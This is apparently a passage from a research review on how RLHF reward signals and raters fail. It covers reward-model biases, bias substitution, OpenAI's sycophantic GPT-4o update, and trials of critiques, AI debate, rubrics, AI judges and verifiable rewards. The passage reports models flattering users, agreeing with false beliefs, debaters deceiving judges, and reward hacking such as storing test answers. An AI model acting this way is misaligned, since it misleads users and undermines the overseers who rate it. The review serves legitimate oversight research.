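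All five reward models penalised hedging. When Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of correct answers, the models' accuracy at picking them over wrong ones fell by 22.6% on average. Among wrong answers, the models preferred plainly stated ones to hedged ones, although the hedged ones would serve a reader better. Zhou and colleagues had found only a slight bias against uncertainty in human choices, so at least some of this penalty may be another small human preference that became larger in the reward models.

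The reward models also scored answers higher when users suggested them. Fein and colleagues took questions on which a reward model ranked the correct answer first, then added a message in which the user suggested a wrong one. The reward models then preferred the wrong answer 24% to 63% of the time, depending on the model. They could already identify the correct answer, so more knowledge alone would not have prevented these errors.

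Some of these biases are fairly easy to reduce. Before it scores an answer, a reward model turns the text into a long list of numbers, h. Fein and colleagues averaged these lists over hedged answers and over plain ones. The difference between the averages, scaled to length 1, gives a direction, p, that represents hedging. They then removed whatever part of each new answer lay along that direction:

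h_new = h − (p · h) p

The reward model scores h_new as usual but is much less sensitive to hedging. The same method reduced the length bias in both directions, and average accuracy on a standard test of reward models fell by less than one percentage point. The method did not work for the bias toward agreeing with users. Weakening the preference for a user's wrong suggestions also weakened the preference for correct ones, or caused other problems, because the reward models did not represent the two separately enough.

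### Training against real reward models

A biased reward model does not always produce a biased language model. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model against one of the newer reward models that had done badly on hedging. Ordinary training barely changed the model's stated confidence or factual accuracy. This is a counterexample to the idea that RLHF inevitably makes models overconfident. The run was fairly short, though, and the starting model was a finished chat model, so earlier training may already have made it somewhat overconfident.

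The trouble began when they tried to make the answers shorter. They subtracted a penalty from the reward:

reward = reward model's score − λ × (number of tokens / 100)

At the strongest setting, λ = 8, an answer that is 34 tokens shorter gains 2.7 points. Lamparth and colleagues ran each setting four times.

| After training | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
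| Average stated confidence | 80% | 84% |
| AUC of stated confidence | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Correct answers to open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

The model became more confident as it became less accurate, and its confidence became a poorer guide to which answers were right. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test did not change, so a developer who used only that test would have missed the problem. Lamparth and colleagues think a length penalty discourages hedging, which adds words and already gets lower scores from reward models. The penalty may also have removed reasoning that helped the model reach the right answer, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations. No people judged the answers, so the experiment also doesn't show whether raters would have found the wrong ones more convincing.

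Lamparth and colleagues call this bias substitution, meaning that fixing one bias leads training to exploit another. They prove that tests on a fixed collection of answers can't reliably reveal it, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer. Training moves the model towards answers that score well under the corrected reward, and a fixed collection may contain few of these. Testers can instead train a model on the corrected reward, or use the reward to select answers, and then measure other features such as confidence and agreement with users. None of the 30 published corrections they reviewed came with enough evidence of this kind.

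One of those corrections aimed to remove the link between length and reward. The average correlation across all answers fell from 0.32 to 0.04, but selection compares answers to the same question. Within questions, all four newer reward models ended up favouring shorter answers, and three had a stronger length bias than before the correction.

Other training experiments report more direct harm. Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, trained four small models on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. Accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test built around common falsehoods, fell by 25% on average. Most of the drop came in the first stage, when the models imitated the answers raters had chosen, before any training against a reward. Raters' choices can thus affect a model even when it has no reward model to exploit. But raters' factual mistakes may not be the cause of the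 drop. The conversational format may have contributed, as in Gudibande and colleagues' imitation experiment.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) describes a pattern closer to the one in the reading experiment. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's answers received the top satisfaction rating, 48% more than before. Misleading language also became more common. On political questions, vague "weasel words" rose by about 10% and unverified claims by about 4%. Satisfaction ratings don't measure whether anyone believed a false claim, so these figures can't be compared directly with a false positive rate.

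How far training shifts a model also depends on how often it already makes the mistake. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* gives an exact formula for the rise in the share of answers that agree with a user's false belief:

rise = p × (1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) / Z

Here p is the share of answers that agreed before training, m₁ is the average weight that training gives to answers that agree, m₀ is the average weight it gives to those that don't, and Z is the average weight over all answers. Suppose agreeing answers get 1.5 times the weight of the others. A model that agreed half the time before training will then agree 60% of the time, while one that agreed 2% of the time will rise only to 3%. By this account, the same biased reward does the most harm on questions where the model is unsure, which are often the ones that raters can't check either. In the paper's experiments, rewards that favoured agreement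 were common, and they changed the model's behaviour in every setting.

### User feedback at OpenAI

The clearest case from a commercial product involved users rather than paid raters. In late April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and within days found that it had become noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April, three days after finishing its release.

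OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It called this an early assessment and published no experiment that isolated the effect of the ratings, so how much they contributed is uncertain. The episode concerned flattery and emotional validation more than factual errors.

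The pre-release tests had the same weakness as the training. OpenAI tried the update on a small group of users, who seemed to like it, and its automatic tests gave good results but did not measure sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released the update on the strength of the users' response, and later wrote that this was the wrong decision.

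## Trials of ways to help or replace the non-expert rater

Researchers have tried to help raters who lack the knowledge or time to check an answer by giving them search results, written explanations, lists of possible errors and transcripts of debates between two AI models. Others have replaced non-expert raters with specialists, AI judges or automatic tests. Nearly all of these trials measured how accurate the verdicts were. Few used the verdicts to train a model, so it is still mostly an assumption that better ratings produce more truthful models.

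### Evidence and explanations

An AI model can help a rater check a claim by finding sources or by explaining whether the claim is true. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) compared these two kinds of help with 80 people from Prolific. Each person judged 20 claims, half of them true, which other people had written from Wikipedia articles to fool readers. One group saw only the claims. Others also saw ten passages from Wikipedia, ChatGPT's verdict with a short explanation based on those passages, or both. The last group saw two ChatGPT explanations, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false.

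| What people saw | Accuracy when ChatGPT's verdict was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's verdict and explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages, verdict and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Explanations for both sides | 73% | 56% |

Over all claims, people were right 59% of the time without help, 73% with the passages and 74% with ChatGPT's explanation. They took about one minute per claim with the explanation and two and a half with the passages. But ChatGPT's verdicts were right on 78% of the claims, so people would have done slightly better by copying them. When the verdict was wrong, people who read the explanation did worse than if they had guessed. The figures in the last column are imprecise because each comes from only about 70 judgements, but the drop is large.

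People who correctly overruled ChatGPT most often did so because its explanation contradicted itself. For example, one explanation rejected the claim that the American judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, then gave those same places for his death and burial. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues also found that contradictions helped people in this way. This cue will become less useful as models contradict themselves less often.

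Showing people explanations both for and against a claim made them rely less on ChatGPT's wrong verdicts, but it also made them less accurate when ChatGPT was right. One false claim was that Joe Torre ranked third among baseball managers for career wins. The explanation for the claim repeated this rank, while the one against it gave his rank as fifth. A reader with only the two explanations can't tell which is wrong.

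Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, studied a task much closer to commercial rating work. The researchers, at Google DeepMind, had people from Prolific check 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers, and built an AI system to check the same sentences. The system splits a sentence into separate claims, searches the web, selects quotations, writes out its reasoning and gives a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and took the most common verdict. They measured confidence as the share of usable verdicts that matched it, so 30 out of 50 would mean 60%.

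The AI system matched the gold label on 87.7% of sentences, compared with 75.1% for individual raters and 80.6% for the majority verdict of several raters. But on the 280 sentences where the system's confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while the raters' majority was right 71.3% of the time. Leaving these sentences to people and the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The gain is small because people judged only about 30 more of the 280 sentences correctly than the AI did, out of 1,918 sentences overall.

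Jain and colleagues then tested which kinds of help improved people's judgements of these doubtful sentences. They compared ten groups of about 72 people, including one that had no help. Accuracy rose significantly only when people saw the search results and selected quotations without the AI's reasoning or verdict. When the AI's hidden verdict was right, this evidence raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When the verdict was wrong, accuracy was 64.0% with the evidence and 61.5% without it, which is not a significant difference.

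Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised raters' accuracy to 86% when the AI was right, but made them significantly less accurate than unaided raters when it was wrong. The two effects roughly cancelled out. Adding the AI's confidence score did not solve this, although Steyvers and colleagues had estimated that wording matched to a model's confidence would help. The score may have failed because the AI's confidence was low on all 280 sentences, so it could do little to distinguish right verdicts from wrong ones.

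Whether a verdict helps therefore depends on how often the AI is right. In Si and colleagues' results, people who saw ChatGPT's explanation were 8 points more accurate than those who saw the passages when ChatGPT was right, and 19 points less accurate when it was wrong. If p is the share of verdicts that are right, the overall difference is:

8p − 19(1 − p)

This is positive when p is above about 70%. By this rough calculation, a good AI checker should show its verdict on most questions, but only its evidence on the ones that are hard for it. But even a checker that is nearly always right could do harm in training, because training rewards the wrong answers that the checker misleads raters into accepting.

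In a further round, Jain and colleagues collected more ratings from people who saw the evidence. When these people judged the doubtful sentences and the AI judged the rest, overall accuracy reached 91.3%. Some of the improvement over 89.3% may have come from practice, because people from the earlier rounds could take part again. By the last round, unaided raters' accuracy on the full set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Showing raters the evidence no longer made a significant difference, and showing them the AI's full output with its confidence made them less accurate.

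The gold labels in this study came from more careful human raters, not from specialists. The results therefore cover mistakes that a careful person can find online and may not apply to mistakes that take expert knowledge to recognize.

### Critiques

A critique points out possible errors in an answer and leaves the verdict to the rater. This should help if checking a suggested error is easier than finding one. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a summary that placed a story in a medieval kingdom. According to the critique, the summary should mention that the setting was a video game. A reader who had missed this could easily confirm it, because the story ended with the name of the game, Minecraft.

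Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to write critiques of summaries. Raters who saw the critiques reported about 50% more flaws than raters working alone. When the researchers had people write deliberately misleading summaries, raters with critiques were also 50% more likely to find the intended flaw. The second result is stronger evidence that critiques help, because the researchers knew the intended flaw was real, while the extra flaws reported in the first could include weak complaints.

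Larger models wrote more helpful critiques, even of their own answers, which were harder to criticize than those of smaller models. But the researchers found no clear sign that, as models grew, their ability to describe a flaw was catching up with their ability to recognize a flawed answer. A model may therefore have information about an error that never reaches the rater.

Two years later, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) tested critiques on code from OpenAI's rating work. Its model, CriticGPT, was a version of GPT-4 trained to find bugs. In one example, a program was supposed to open only files inside a folder called "/safedir", and checked that the file's path started with those characters. CriticGPT flagged this as insecure, partly because a folder with a similar name would pass the check. The program would accept a file in "/safedir2", for example.

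CriticGPT was trained on human ratings, so it could have learned to write convincing complaints about correct code. To reduce this risk, the researchers paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into programs and describe them. When the contractors then ranked critiques of these programs, they knew about at least one real bug in each and could tell whether a critique had found it.

CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than contractors who reviewed the code themselves, even though the contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each review. McAleese and colleagues think the gap arose mainly because the contractors wrote fewer comments. Some contractors also didn't know a particular software library, which made them non-experts on that question despite their experience.

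The weakness was false alarms. CriticGPT invented bugs and complained about trivial points much more often than people did. The researchers could adjust this by generating 28 critiques of each program and choosing the one with the highest total:

reward model's score + length bonus × number of passages criticized

A larger bonus selects longer critiques, which find more real bugs but raise more false alarms. McAleese and colleagues say they don't know which balance would be best for training. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's critiques covered about as many real problems as CriticGPT alone and raised fewer false alarms, though still more than contractors who worked without it.

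False alarms matter more when real errors are rare. As an invented example, suppose 50 of 1,000 answers contain a serious error, and a critic flags 80% of these and 10% of the sound answers. It would flag 40 bad answers and 95 good ones, so only about 30% of its warnings would be correct. Raters who can't check the warnings would either reject many good answers or learn to ignore the critic.

McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a contractor had already rated "flawless". Most of this data was not code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, other contractors reviewed the answer together with the critique. In 24% of cases, they said the critique had identified a problem that substantially lowered their rating. When contractors re-rated "flawless" answers without critiques, they gave similarly low ratings to only 6%. Part of this difference comes from selection,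 since the first group contained only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem. There were also no gold labels, so some contractors may have accepted a persuasive but mistaken critique.

The researchers did not train a model on the ratings people gave with CriticGPT's help. They note that critics might remove some human biases and introduce new ones. If all raters use the same critic, they may share its mistakes.

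### Debate

A critic that raises false alarms could itself be criticized. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed a debate in which two AI models defend different answers and a person decides who is right. The method relies on lies being harder to tell convincingly than to expose. If so, a judge who can't answer the question directly may still be able to tell which side has the better case.

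The early trials were discouraging. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, hired writers to argue for a right and a wrong answer to questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words. Each writer also chose short quotations as evidence. Crowdworkers then had 90 seconds to look at the story and choose an answer. They did best when they saw the quotations without the arguments.

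The arguments in that trial did not respond to each other, so the researchers added a round of replies in a follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022). Judges had up to five minutes for each decision. Those who saw the replies chose the right answer 72.2% of the time, compared with 74.8% for those who saw only the story and quotations. The difference was not statistically significant.

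Later trials used questions from the same collection of stories but got much better results. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues recruited mostly members of New York University's debate team for *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). The debaters could read the story, while the judge saw only their arguments and short quotations that software had verified as genuine. Khan, Hughes and colleagues used a similar design with AI debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Both studies compared debate with "consultancy", in which a single adviser argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time.

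| Trial | Debaters | Judge's access to the story | Accuracy with debate | Accuracy in the comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, two rounds | People | Full text for up to five minutes, and quotations | 72% | 75% with text and quotations but no arguments |
| Michael and colleagues | People | Confirmed quotations only | 84% | 74% with one adviser |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | Confirmed quotations only | 78% | 80% with one adviser |
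| Khan and colleagues | AI models | Confirmed quotations only | 88% | 78% with one adviser, 60% with no help |

The most important difference is probably whether the judge had access to the story. Parrish and colleagues' judges could look through it, so the arguments had little to add, whereas Khan and colleagues' judges could learn what was in it only from the arguments. The later trials also ran debates for more rounds, which gave each side more chances to answer the other.

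The comparison groups differed too. Parrish and colleagues tested whether arguments helped judges who already had the quotations. The later trials had no group that saw only the quotations, so some of the benefit in those trials may have come from the evidence rather than the debate. But evidence can't be the whole explanation, because judges did worse with Michael and colleagues' single advisers, who quoted more of the story than the debaters did (5.8%, compared with 3.5%). A dishonest single adviser could choose misleading passages, with no opponent to supply the missing ones. In 52% of the mistakes judges made with a single human adviser, the adviser was dishonest and the judge had failed to get the key evidence from them.

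The comparison also favors debate because the adviser is wrong half the time, which Michael and colleagues describe as a worst case for RLHF. Ordinary AI assistants are right far more often, so debate might have less of an advantage over them.

In Michael and colleagues' trial, GPT-4 debaters helped judges no more than a single GPT-4 adviser did. The debaters used few new quotations and often repeated old ones. GPT-4 advisers were also unconvincing when they argued for the wrong answer. Judges were right 87% of the time in those cases, compared with 74% when the adviser argued for the right answer. Human advisers arguing for the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time. Michael and colleagues conclude that debate may become more useful as models get better at arguing and deceiving.

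Khan and colleagues tested this idea by generating up to 16 versions of an argument and using the one that another model rated most persuasive. GPT-4-Turbo, acting as the judge, chose the right answer more often when both debaters were more persuasive, but less often when a single adviser was. This suggests that rewarding models for persuading a judge is less dangerous if an equally able opponent can reply. But these tests used an AI judge, and the debaters could support their claims with confirmed quotations. Khan and colleagues expect that without the quotations, a dishonest debater could invent a different version of the story.

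Debate also takes time. Michael and colleagues scored their judges with a formula that penalized delay:

score = log₂(probability given to the right answer) − 0.05 × number of times the judge continued the debate

A judge who assigns a 90% probability to the right answer after continuing the debate twice scores −0.25, while one who assigns it 10% scores −3.42. A judge who gives even odds at the start scores −1. Judges averaged −0.89 for debates between people and −1.20 for debates between GPT-4 models. Judges of the AI debates chose the right answer 78% of the time, but they would have scored better on average by giving even odds at the start. A few confident mistakes and the penalties for extra rounds lowered their scores more than the debates improved them.

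#### Debates about facts

More recent trials used factual claims instead of fiction, and judges may already have opinions about such claims. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. They judged claims that experts had checked against journal articles, such as whether homemade cloth masks block fewer germs than surgical ones. Both the debaters and the single advisers were versions of GPT-4o with access to reference sources.

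Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while a single adviser left it almost unchanged (61.4% before and 60.0% after) because right advisers improved accuracy and wrong ones reduced it. In the detailed results, people ended up agreeing with the adviser 84% of the time when it was right and 63% of the time when it was wrong. People with mainstream views switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 23% of sessions with an adviser, compared with 9% of debates.

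Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, and less familiar subjects, such as supersonic aircraft and "mirror life". They ran five versions of the experiment with 507 people in total, chosen so that about half started with a false belief about the subject. People who read a debate went from 41.3% right to 57.6%, a significant gain. People who questioned a single adviser went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

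The gain from debate is smaller than it looks because the debate group began below 50%, so people who ignored the debate and guessed would also have improved, to about 50%. With around 90 people in that group, the final 57.6% is within the margin of error of guessing. Unlike Khan and colleagues' debaters, these debaters had no special access to a source text, which may be why their judges remained so much less accurate than Khan's.

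Carro and colleagues calculated that having judges vote in small groups after reading the debates, with more weight given to confident judges, would have raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate did not improve their accuracy.

Researchers have begun to use debate to train models as well as to help people. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which training through debate reduced reward hacking compared with ordinary training on AI feedback. They also cite one in which training improved mathematical reasoning but the debaters learned to exploit the weaker AI judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes Engels and colleagues' tests of four kinds of oversight. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability, but all four worked less often as the supervised system became stronger.

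### Experts and scoring rubrics

A developer can also replace the non-expert with someone who knows the subject. An expert would probably notice a false claim about blood thinners or quicksort. But experts are expensive, overlook some errors and can disagree even after training, as the psychiatrists who rated mental health advice did. They also may not know enough about the particular question. McAleese and colleagues' programmers had years of experience but did not know every library.

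A scoring rubric makes an expert's knowledge available to other raters. The expert writes a list of things that a good answer should contain or avoid, and raters or an AI judge check each item. A rubric for the quicksort question might look like this:

| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| Says that quicksort is usually fast | 1 |
| Says that the standard version is much slower on some lists | 3 |
| Gives an example of such a list | 1 |
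| Says that quicksort is always fast | −3 |

A rater who has never studied algorithms could use this rubric. If the assertive wrong answer made only that claim and the first one, the rater would give it at most −2 points, while a correct, hedged answer would earn at least 4. The rater no longer has to decide which answer sounds more knowledgeable, because the expert has already decided what counts as correct.

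The rubric covers only what the expert thought to include. Suppose an answer earns all five points, then adds that choosing the dividing element at random guarantees a fast result on every list. This is false, because random choice makes slow runs very unlikely but not impossible. The rater couldn't mark the answer down for this error, because no rubric item covers it. If developers trained a model on this rubric, it would learn to include the listed points but not to avoid other errors.

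Rubrics also work best when the expert knows the answer in advance. An expert can list the main facts about quicksort, but not what a good solution to an unsolved problem would contain. A rubric for an unsolved problem can list general qualities such as sound reasoning, but then a rater needs expertise to apply it.

### AI judges

AI judges are better than typical crowdworkers at some kinds of fact-checking. Jain and colleagues' system beat both individual raters and their majority verdict on sentences from Gemini's answers. Arena now uses AI agents with web search to check more claims than people could. These systems do best when a claim is narrow and good sources are available online.

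Choosing the better of two specialist answers is harder. Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach*, wrote 25 requests about diet and 25 about mental health. Ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists compared pairs of AI answers in their own field, and AI judges compared the same pairs. The AI judges agreed with the dietitians' overall preferences 68% of the time and with the psychologists' 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

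The judges weren't necessarily wrong in the remaining cases, because experts disagree with each other too, and the preferences covered qualities such as empathy and clarity as well as accuracy. Still, the judges did little better than Reddit upvotes, which matched experts' preferences 62% of the time in Xu and colleagues' study of a different set of questions. The judges were also 2024 models, and newer ones have considerably more knowledge of both subjects.

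More knowledge may not be enough for questions that call for research judgement. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked models to choose the better of two AI safety research proposals. The best model matched experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. The test had only 92 pairs, so luck could account for part of the model's lead over the 50% expected by chance. Sarah Wang's *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (2026) describes a November rerun in which two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it, so a newer model is not necessarily a better judge of research proposals.

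To find out which of two proposals is better, someone would have to carry out both projects and compare what they produced, and even then luck would affect the result. The experts' labels are therefore a weaker standard than a test or a proof, although they are probably the best one available before the research is done.

AI judges can also be persuaded. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, Claude Sonnet 4 answered 84.4% of questions correctly on its own, but 76.6% after a single adviser argued for a right or wrong answer. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. A model trained with an AI judge instead of human raters therefore still has an incentive to be persuasive. Different arguments succeed with an AI judge, and the model can try far more of them than it could on a person.

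Some of these judges started with more knowledge than the people in the study, so debate could help them less. A developer would need to test each judge on questions with known answers and repeat the test as the debaters improved, because a judge that today's arguments don't mislead may still be misled by a model that has trained against it.

### Tests and proof checkers

A verifiable reward is based on an automatic check of whether the answer is correct, instead of a human rater's judgment. The check might be a set of tests for a program or an answer key for a mathematics problem. In the simplest version, a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and any other answer earns 0. Persuasive features of the answer, such as a confident tone, do not affect the reward.

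Proof checkers offer the strongest version of this. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026, and that he had found it with Anthropic's AI model, Claude. The hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Lean's community certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks.

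No human rater could have judged this proof by reading it, because 17 million lines at ten seconds each would take about 24 years of full-time work. A mathematician would also have had good reason to doubt any claimed proof of such a famous problem, however well written. With a Lean proof, people need to confirm only that the formal statement expresses the intended theorem and that the checking software works, each of which is far less work than following the argument.

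The check covers only the requirements in the statement. Suppose someone asks for a sorting program with a proof that its output is always in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, so the statement also has to require that the output contain exactly the same items as the input. Even then, the statement doesn't cover speed, so a version of quicksort that is very slow on some lists would pass.

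Tests of programs can also miss faults, because they cover only some of the possible inputs. A simple version of quicksort that always uses the first item to divide the list is slow on long lists that are already in order, but it would pass any number of tests on short or shuffled lists. A model could even earn the reward with a program that stores the expected answers to the tests. Wen and colleagues' reward was an extreme case, because it depended on only the two simplest tests.

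Many questions can't be put in this form. A checker can confirm that a drug dose was calculated correctly from a patient's weight, but not that the drug is right for that patient. The answer to a cardiology question may depend on incomplete evidence, on how the patient describes a symptom and on which risks the patient will accept. Someone still has to judge whether the answer is sound, and that person may not know enough cardiology to check it.
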